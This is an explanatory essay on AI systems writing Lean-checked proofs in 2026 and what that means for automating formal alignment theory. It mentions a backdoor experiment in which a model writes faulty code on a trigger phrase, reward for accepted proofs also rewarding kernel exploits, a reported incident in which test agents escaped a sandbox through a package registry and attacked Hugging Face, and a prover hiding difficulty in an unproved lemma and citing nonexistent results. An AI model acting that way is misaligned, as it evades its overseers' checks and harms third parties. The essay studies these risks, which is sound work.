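# AI Theorem Proving and the Prospects for Automating Alignment Theory

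## What are proof assistants, and what is alignment theory?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people, including systems more capable than the people who build them. This is hard because a capable system may carry out its instructions in ways its designers didn't foresee, and they may be unable to correct it afterwards. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models. Others use mathematics to define what an agent, a goal or a good decision is, and prove theorems about these concepts.

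In 2026, AI systems began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics, and they delivered many of the proofs as computer code that a program called a proof assistant can check. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of code, which is far too many for anyone to read.

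### A very small proof

In a proof assistant, people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks the proofs mechanically. The idea is about a century old. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements in which each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Hardly anybody writes mathematics this way, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper in Hilbert's system. A proof assistant makes the standard practical because the author writes something fairly short and the software expands it into a full chain of steps before checking it.

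Most recent AI-written formal proofs use a proof assistant called Lean. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual, and the first release followed in June 2014. The complete Lean example below, adapted from the chapter *Quantifiers and Equality* in the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, shows that the sum of two even numbers is even.

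```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines even numbers. `Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and ∃ means "there exists", so n is even if there is some k with n = 2 × k. The next two lines, up to the second `:=`, are the statement that for any m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even. `hm` is the label for the assumption that m is even, and `hn` is the label for the assumption that n is even.

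The rest is the proof, which unpacks the two assumptions to get a number j with m = 2 × j and a number k with n = 2 × k. It then gives j + k as the number whose double is m + n. This works because m + n is 2 × j + 2 × k, which equals 2 × (j + k) by the distributive law, called `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library.

The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each proof, now checks this one. The chapter *Propositions and Proofs* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4 explains that Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. When the kernel accepts the proof, a double blue check mark appears next to the theorem in the editor. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the mark means that the kernel has accepted a proof of this statement from the definitions, theorems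 and axioms in the file and its imports. If the proof had used j + k + 1 instead, the calculation would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

An author who has a statement but no proof can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a proof of anything, including false statements, so it attaches a warning. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* recommends planning a long proof by writing it from the top down with `sorry` in every gap, checking that Lean accepts the outline, and then replacing each `sorry` with an argument. A file of definitions and theorems with `sorry` in place of every proof is an exact list of what remains to be proved, and is convenient to give to an AI prover.

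For most mathematics, people writing Lean proofs import Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Rothgang's slides *Introduction to Mathlib* put it at 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, but large parts of mathematics are still missing. In a February 2026 forum thread, *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, the mathematician Johan Commelin noted that Mathlib then had 124,201 definitions. He guessed that this was perhaps a tenth, or less, of what papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, would require. His guess concerns pure mathematics, where the definitions already exist on paper and only need to be written in Lean.

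### Four jobs

Researchers have to choose a concept worth studying, define it formally, and state a theorem about it before they can prove the theorem. The even-number example makes the proof look like the main task because everyone already agrees on what an even number is.

Choosing a concept and defining it are separate steps, even for a concept as simple as evenness. The Lean tutorial *Inductively Defined Propositions* gives both the definition above and a procedure that assigns "true" to 0 and flips the answer with each step up, so that 1 gets "false" and 2 gets "true". The two definitions look quite different, but one can prove that they pick out the same numbers, so it matters little which one a mathematician adopts. Two sensible-looking definitions of deception by an AI system, however, could easily disagree about real cases, and then a theorem about one would not tell us whether the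 same result holds for the other.

Proof automation is AI that finds proofs of statements it is given. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, explained in the magazine Asterisk that a proof assistant can check a proof once somebody has one, while an automated prover has to find it.

Formalization is the work of writing an informal definition, statement or proof in a proof assistant's language, and autoformalization is the same work done by an AI. Autoformalization helps with writing definitions and statements. Marblestone describes a recipe for it that Christian Szegedy, then at Google, outlined in 2020. The recipe is to train one translator from ordinary mathematical writing into code, check the code with a verifier, then train a second translator from the code back into English and see whether its output matches the original. Google DeepMind later used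 a similar translator to make training material for AlphaProof, its system for competition problems. Some of the translations missed the intended meaning, but this did little harm to training because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular claim is true needs the translation to preserve the claim's meaning.

Autoformalization has made translating existing mathematics much faster. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and then set out to have a computer check the proof because the journal's referees could not certify all of it. The formalization took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. The Indian Express, which reported both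 figures in October 2026, pointed out that Claude was translating a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof and had not discovered a new one. Number theorists had also settled the main concepts in that proof long before.

Researchers still have to choose the concepts, even with both tools. An autoformalizer can turn a vague idea into a definition, but the kernel will accept valid proofs about that definition even if it is a poor one.

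### Three kinds of alignment research

Alignment research can be divided into three kinds that involve these jobs to very different degrees, though the borders between the kinds are open to dispute.

Some researchers do experiments on trained models. For example, they might train a language model to write subtly faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, put the model through ordinary safety training, and count how often the phrase still triggers faulty code. Nobody knows how to derive the answer from first principles, so they have to run the model to find out.

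Formal alignment theory states its results as definitions and theorems. One example concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that play this game once, can read each other's source code, and act on what they can prove about their opponent. They found that some programs cooperate robustly with each other and that no opponent can exploit them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses this result.

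Pre-formal conceptual work decides what the question, the concepts and the assumptions should be before anyone can state a theorem. One such concept is corrigibility. A corrigible agent reasons as if it might be incomplete or dangerously flawed, so it has no incentive to stop people from correcting it. Soares and Fallenstein had no formal definition of this in 2014, but they could explain, without a theorem, why some obvious attempts to capture the idea fail. If the agent is made uncertain about what is valuable, it keeps learning from people, but it would still resist changes to the framework by which it learns, and that framework may be the flawed part. If it is instead penalized for manipulation and deception, it has a reason to look for conduct that falls just outside the technical definitions of those words.

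### The agenda of 2014

The agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest early record of what formal theory set out to do. They argued that extensive testing combined with intuition was not enough to justify trust in a smarter-than-human system. As an example, they cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator. The search instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features its designers thought relevant.

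Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a precise account of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why the actual system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone builds the system, but the problem can be studied now. They compared this to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to build, but later programmers knew from Shannon's description what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. MIRI hoped to provide a similar description for general intelligence, and its plan centered on four topics.

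The first problem was realistic world models. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that receives one bit at a time from an environment, which may be any computable process. The learner gives simpler processes more weight and is scored on how well it predicts the next bit. It is separate from the world it studies, whereas a real AI system is physically part of its world. MIRI wanted a corresponding definition for such a system, one that would specify which environments contain the agent, what makes one environment simpler than another, and how the agent is scored.

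Decision theory studies which of an agent's available actions is best. Suppose a deterministic program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, which leads to defection. But the copy must make the same move as the program, so the program would do better by cooperating. A satisfactory theory has to describe what would happen if the program did something it is not going to do. It also has to handle opponents that are only near-copies, such as one that makes the same choice 98% of the time.

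The problem of logical uncertainty arises because ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. A real reasoner can know the exact design of a complicated machine and still be unable to work out which of two chutes a ball will drop from. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can approximate it. Ruling out definitions in this way is one of the more useful things theorems do in this field.

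Self-trust, which MIRI calls "Vingean reflection", concerns an agent that builds or becomes something smarter than itself. The agent cannot predict everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is sound too because it is similar. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument. A consistent formal system that is strong enough cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent cannot use such a system to prove that a successor using the same system is sound. MIRI had only partial solutions, in simplified models.

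Soares and Fallenstein's agenda sets out fourteen "technical problems". Nearly all are about what the right formal object is or how to construct it, and very few resemble a theorem that needs a proof, so in 2014, at least, formal alignment theory lacked definitions more than proofs.

Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to take over much of computer science, and for their agenda they deliberately picked topics that they thought people could not safely delegate to machines. They argued that it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is, and that no alignment problem can be safely delegated to a system with incentives to deceive its programmers. Proof assistants weaken the objection about deception when the task is to produce a proof, since with suitable precautions a kernel can check a proof from an untrustworthy source. They don't address the first objection,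 because people may still be unsure what they should ask for.

There is a fairly strong case that automating proofs would make alignment theory easier to automate, and that this would happen before experiments are automated. Theorists need no training runs, and a machine can check their proofs, whereas experimenters must wait for models to train and then argue about what the results mean. One argument against this is that theorists have other work to do before they can prove anything. If alignment theory still needs a good definition of corrigibility, a machine that can prove every true statement it is given may still not supply one.

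## How far has AI proof automation come?

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its strongest proof-search system had solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried. In November, Alpöge and Claude produced a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Proof automation improved very quickly in 2026, but the two results are hard to compare because DeepMind's system worked through a long list of problems by itself, while Alpöge spent weeks guiding Claude on a single problem.

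### Propose, check, revise

Most AI systems that write formal proofs use some version of the same loop. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson et al., 2026) describes it in about its simplest form. A language model receives a Lean file that contains a theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should be. It writes a candidate proof, and Lean compiles the file. If compilation fails, the model gets the error messages. If the file compiles but still contains a `sorry`, the model gets a list of what remains to be proved at that point. In either case, the model writes itself notes on what went wrong and revises the proof. Once no errors or gaps remain, a second model checks that the first has not altered the theorem or exploited a loophole. The loop stops when a proof passes or the budget runs out.

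The error messages are specific enough to act on. *OProver* (2026) lists common ones and their usual repairs. For example, when an automatic proof command fails, the model writes out the steps the command was supposed to find. When part of the goal remains unproved, it adds an intermediate lemma or splits the problem into cases.

Requena and colleagues measured how much each part of the loop contributes, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. Making many independent attempts without feedback was inefficient and almost never proved the hardest theorems. Showing the model the errors from its previous attempt gave the largest improvement. Memory came second: a model that kept its own notes proved about 7% more theorems, at a 20% lower total cost, than one that reread its last five attempts. Tools for searching Mathlib helped less. It makes sense that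 feedback matters most, because an error message identifies which part of a long proof to fix, while a fresh attempt discards the parts that worked.

Accepted proofs are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model many statements and reward it for each proof that Lean accepts, so no person has to grade the proofs. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to an accepted proof. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, was an early success of this method. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it learned to imitate steps from human-written libraries such as Mathlib before it trained on machine-translated problems.

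The main difficulty with this kind of training is that the prover earns no reward on problems it never solves. Requena and colleagues describe two remedies. Developers can have another model write practice problems the prover can barely solve, or they can break a hard theorem into smaller goals and train the prover on the ones it proves.

### How elaborate does the system need to be?

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), the May study from Google DeepMind, is the first large test of this approach on open problems. It tested a basic agent and a much more elaborate one, both built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic agent runs many copies of the loop, which don't communicate. In the elaborate agent, the copies share a pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model compares and rates these for plausibility, clarity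 and novelty, and the copies mostly continue from the highly rated ones. The copies can also hand individual steps to AlphaProof.

The team ran the elaborate agent on all 353 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that had a Lean statement in a public collection. It solved 9, including two from 1970.

Problem 125 is a good example of how the agent works. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and B the set whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether, as N grows, the share of numbers up to N that are the sum of a member of A and a member of B stays above some fixed positive level.

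The agent guessed that it does not, and wrote a proof with one large lemma that AlphaProof failed to prove. The agent then split the lemma into smaller ones. The first is that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4, and the second is that the sums leave gaps near these powers. For instance, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. AlphaProof proved all the smaller lemmas, and the full argument uses gaps like this one to thin out the sums by induction.

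Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. This excludes what the team spent finding out which problems the agent could solve, since it failed on the other 344. People also had to check that the Lean statements matched what Erdős had meant. Problem 125 originally referred only to "density", and the agent first settled a reading of that word that turned out to be wrong. After the correction, it solved the intended problem as well.

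When the agent failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and left its proof as `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also relied on supposedly established results that did not exist in the literature. A reader might miss either problem in an ordinary written proof, but Lean will not accept a finished proof that contains one.

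The elaborate design mattered less than the team had expected. When they later ran the basic agent on the nine problems the elaborate agent had solved, it solved all nine. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of them, including problem 125, but cost roughly twice as much on the rest. Because the comparison covers only these nine problems, it doesn't show how the basic agent would have done on the whole list. The choice of language model mattered a great deal. With smaller models, the basic agent solved none of the nine. AlphaProof by itself also solved none.

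The same study tried 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences, and proved 44 of them. In August, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested newer models on the same conjectures with little more than a command line, a text editor and Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147. On a random sample of 100, with a limit of $200 per conjecture, the best model settled 44. Neither letting the models search 476,000 mathematics papers nor using a more complicated agent changed the score.

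The jump from 44 to 147 overstates the advantage of simplicity, because Adamczewski's models were two to three months newer than DeepMind's. DeepMind's team also reviewed by hand the statements it had proved, whereas Adamczewski took the Lean translations as they were and expects that some are wrong. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) removed the first problem by using the same language model for both approaches. On five open Erdős problems, their simple loop was more cost-effective than DeepMind's elaborate agent. They also found that simple loops differ a lot from one another, and that a fast, reliable connection to Lean accounts for much of the difference.

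Some evidence on the other side comes from systems that write proofs in ordinary English. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, even with expert guidance, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. Pharos, a system that organizes many copies of the same model like a research group, found one by itself in 20 hours. Liu helped develop these systems and chose the cases, so the cases show only that organization can help. It may help more in English, where no kernel checks the proof and the system has to criticize its own work.

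A problem can be listed as open simply because it has been neglected, so these figures do not show that AI can solve a third of the open problems in mathematics. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that an "open" label in the main catalogue of Erdős problems roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. According to Liu, one of the problems for which an AI system produced a proof in January 2026 had appeared on a Chinese team selection test in 2012. For 47% of Adamczewski's conjectures, the database entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 open targets from a collection of research conjectures and settled eight.

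Low success rates don't rule out automation, however. A researcher who can try hundreds of lemmas for a few dollars each may be happy if only a small share are proved. Much of formal alignment theory has also received little attention, so cheap provers might find easy results there that nobody has looked for.

### The results of autumn 2026

The famous results came from much larger efforts. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. In September OpenAI released a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points out that the official wording of the problem permits this version, but that the proof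 leaves open the better-known question of whether a flow can break down without the force.

According to OpenAI, around 10,000 agents worked in parallel and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They had a proposed proof after 88 hours and took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

People still made some important decisions. At the start of September, OpenAI heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, which helped persuade the company to try its new model on the open ones. The rumor was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to prove a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. When some of OpenAI's agents also made progress on an Euler problem, the company moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes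 and passed useful findings between groups.

OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. Even so, a rumor that such problems are now solvable helps in deciding where to use 130 billion tokens. Liu puts the Lean proof at about 230,000 lines and notes a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts list no human authors. One contains a claimed proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number smaller than 1.

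OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results, so a manuscript does not correspond to a solved problem, and dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give a success rate. According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking agent from Liu's collaboration later found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Liu doesn't say how serious the mistakes were, but they suggest that readers should treat the unformalized manuscripts as claims rather than established results, although some are very good.

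Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He also claims to have proved the generalized version, which covers a wider family of functions. He says the work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that resembles whole-number arithmetic. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers.

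The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge says that he found a substitute for this technique, a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He says that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may not make sense. Alpöge's recollection, which is the only evidence for this division, suggests that the human share started large and became small by the end.

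Two organizations that maintain Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis a day later. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete human-readable account and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

On the same day in November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that smooth flows can break down even without an outside force, which would settle the harder version of the Navier–Stokes problem. They relied heavily on AI, and the proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and they had not released its numerical part.

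### Old ideas or new ones?

An AI system may settle a famous problem by combining existing techniques, or it may need a new concept. The difference matters for alignment theory, which still lacks good concepts. An AI that is excellent at combining existing techniques may be much less useful there.

The first historically significant AI proof, in May 2026, seems to have combined existing ideas from distant areas of mathematics. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured, using number fields, which belong to algebraic number theory. The number theory already existed, but many able people had missed its connection to the problem for 80 years. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026)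 reports that nobody had successfully applied ideas from this branch to the problem before, and that mathematicians soon used related techniques to solve other problems.

Mathematicians who read OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis recognized many of the ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that it uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He had never expected to see the result in his lifetime, so he doesn't seem to consider combining known ideas a minor skill.

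Another of the October manuscripts, on Landau–Siegel zeros, provides a more detailed test because people have examined its proof closely. These are hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function that would lie very close to 1 and badly disturb the expected pattern of the primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to rule them out, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that seeing the proof was "quite emotional". Within weeks, mathematicians had produced much simpler versions, mostly in conversation with AI models. Ben Green of Oxford wrote one that Terence Tao called particularly elegant, though Green said he claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, reduced the argument to three pages while trying to use more elementary, classical tools.

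A three-page argument may still contain a new idea. But if classical tools are enough, experts failed for decades at a problem that did not require a new theory. They may have overestimated how often hard problems need one, in which case recombining known tools could solve more of these problems than expected.

The Riemann proof is the most interesting case and the least understood. After a first look, Keating said it uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof and called it several orders of magnitude more shocking. Claude and Alpöge therefore did not simply extend OpenAI's argument, though it is unclear whether the ingredients are new to mathematics. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to know how much of the proof is conceptual theory-building and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it,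 said that mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what it is.

In March, Tao said that problems like this one are prized partly because they seem to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unrelated areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The public evidence so far points toward a new connection. Alpöge began with a method from 1969, and early reviewers describe a core idea as extending methods from the Weil conjectures, the family of results that includes Stepanov's theorem, to whole numbers. The substitute for Stepanov's calculus could still turn out to be a new concept, but Alpöge credits himself with that step. The sources therefore contain no clear example of an AI system inventing a concept that mathematicians have examined and accepted as new.

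This is a weak reason to think AI can't do it, because people who were confident about the limits of these systems have been wrong over the past year. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and professional forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

A stronger reason for caution about alignment theory is that people had written the question beforehand in all of the famous cases. When an AI invents a concept in the middle of a proof, there is a clear test of the concept, which is whether the proof goes through. In one case in the DeepMind study, the system also chose part of the claim. Researchers studying an optimization algorithm left its parameter schedule blank and asked for a proof that the algorithm converges at a certain rate, and the system found a schedule and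 a proof together. This worked because the researchers had already decided that faster convergence was better. To leave the definition of corrigibility blank in the same way, researchers would first have to say what the right definition must let them prove.

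## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis correct although nobody had read all of it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four reasons: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. These criteria come from a blog post published on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge released his proof.

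### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge proved a statement that was already in Mathlib under the name `RiemannHypothesis` and that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. People therefore had to be sure only of one short statement and the definitions behind it, above all the definition of the zeta function, and could leave checking the proof to machines.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and got the same exported file of fully expanded proofs, so they could be confident they were all checking the same proofs. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly.

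A library that compiles may not prove what it seems to prove. Lean lets authors introduce their own notation, which a dishonest author could use to make an easy theorem look like the Riemann hypothesis. Community members therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, checked this statement against the theorem in Alpöge's library, and the two matched exactly. Jason Rute (2025) had proposed a tool of this sort on a Lean forum, for cases where one party writes the statement and an untrusted agent supplies the proof.

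Several checkers then tested whether the proof was valid. They worked on the exported file, which contains only data, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and a malicious library could use this to interfere with the checking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the results. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in a little over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, although Sutherland had to raise a limit on the number of computing steps for five of them.

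Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because the editor can show a blue check mark next to a theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma. The Lean Language Reference explains that Lean treats each `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an extra axiom, so listing the axioms a theorem depends on reveals any gap, even one deep in an imported file.

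The reports disagree on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The communities' statement of 21 November says it had, but ENTER.CO reports that two checks with that kernel were still running on 22 November, although it had already accepted every file separately. The disagreement matters little, because nanoda and con-leche had accepted the whole export by then.

### What stays on trust

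Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, ask what a formal proof would leave open, and compare AI-written mathematics with a failure of computer security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, or sandbox, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kang and Kim, a machine-checked proof that nothing could escape from the sandbox would have guaranteed this only under four conditions. The verifier would have to be sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs, the theory in which the proof is written consistent, the definitions adequate, and the formal model an accurate match for the deployed system.

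Consistency is probably the least worrying of these. Gödel's theorem implies that Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency, so people have to assume it or prove it in a stronger theory. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. All Lean proofs share this one assumption of consistency, and specialists have studied such questions for a century.

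If a consistent theory proves that something never happens, the claim is true. Suppose a theory proved the sandbox safe when it was not. Some input would then lead to an escape after a finite number of steps. The theory could also prove that the escape occurs, by a proof that goes through the run step by step, so the theory would be inconsistent.

The definitions are a more practical concern. Kang and Kim note that OpenAI's October catalogue of formal proofs includes the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with 7/8 as the bound, and lists its own review status as unchecked. The kernel treats this statement the same way as the carefully vetted one in Mathlib. Reservoir's *New Foundations is consistent*, a Lean project about an alternative set theory, warns that Lean can check the proofs but not whether the definitions and theorems match their intended English meaning.

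A proof about a model applies to a deployed system only if the model matches that system, a condition that doesn't arise in pure mathematics. The agents escaped through a package registry, a service for downloading software. In its tests, OpenAI treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Even with a valid proof about a model that omitted this second ability, the agents would still have escaped. A theorem about abstract programs that play the prisoner's dilemma doesn't face this problem until somebody applies it to a real AI system.

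### Faults in the kernel

In 2026, people using AI tools found several ways to make Lean's proof-checking kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. This unsoundness is a problem because every statement follows from `False`. Anyone with a proof of `False` can therefore "prove" both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

Patrick Hulin found one such fault with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Comparator checks proofs out of reach of such code, so its users were safe.

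The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure for generating whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` three days later, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. This time comparator offered no protection if it used only the official kernel.

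Nanoda did not have the same fault. However, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both the official kernel and an unrelated, recently fixed bug in nanoda. Two checkers can therefore both accept a bad proof even if they have no bug in common. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list another fault that could fool comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker.

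Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe the repairs. One fault was in how the kernel stored which expressions are equal. After finding that A equals B and B equals C, it also recorded that A equals C. This inference is correct, but the kernel's direct test sometimes fails to confirm it. The kernel could therefore give different results for the same comparison depending on what it had checked before, and a carefully built file could use this inconsistency to prove `False`. The kernel now stores only the results of comparisons it has directly tested.

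Another fault arose when the kernel checked whether an expression was a proposition, whose proofs it handles differently from ordinary data. If it couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as not being a proposition instead of rejecting it. Nanoda also accepted the resulting bogus proof. This fault was an exception to the reasonable rule, given in the Hindustan Times, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

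The third route was through the software that runs the kernel. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. An attacker with enough memory could make this count overflow, so that Lean reused an object's memory while the kernel still needed it. Checkers that don't run on Lean's own software were unaffected.

A fault outside the kernel can also produce a misleading check mark. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with blue check marks beside it in Lean 4.33.1. The proof exploited a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text strings. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

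An honest mathematician is unlikely to run into these problems. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, each of the three routes Selsam reported needs a deliberately constructed input. The risk is greater with an AI prover, because training that rewards every accepted proof will also reward an exploit. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and it lists unaligned AI among the situations that call for its strictest procedure, which uses comparator together with outside checkers.

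The Riemann proof went through an even stricter procedure. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. An exploit would have had to get past both of these and several independently written checkers, so a kernel fault is very unlikely to explain why the proof passed. A new AI-written theorem that has only been checked in someone's editor deserves less confidence.

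### One proof, or a million tests

Kang and Kim also argue that mathematics and security require opposite kinds of claims. One failing input is enough to show that a program can fail, and anybody can confirm this by running the program. Logicians call such an example a witness. The claim that a theorem has a proof works in the same way, with the proof as the witness. But the claim that a program never fails is about every possible input, and passing a million tests does not show that the program will pass the next one. In the title of Kang and Kim's paper, Σ₁ stands for claims that something exists and Π₁ for claims about all cases.

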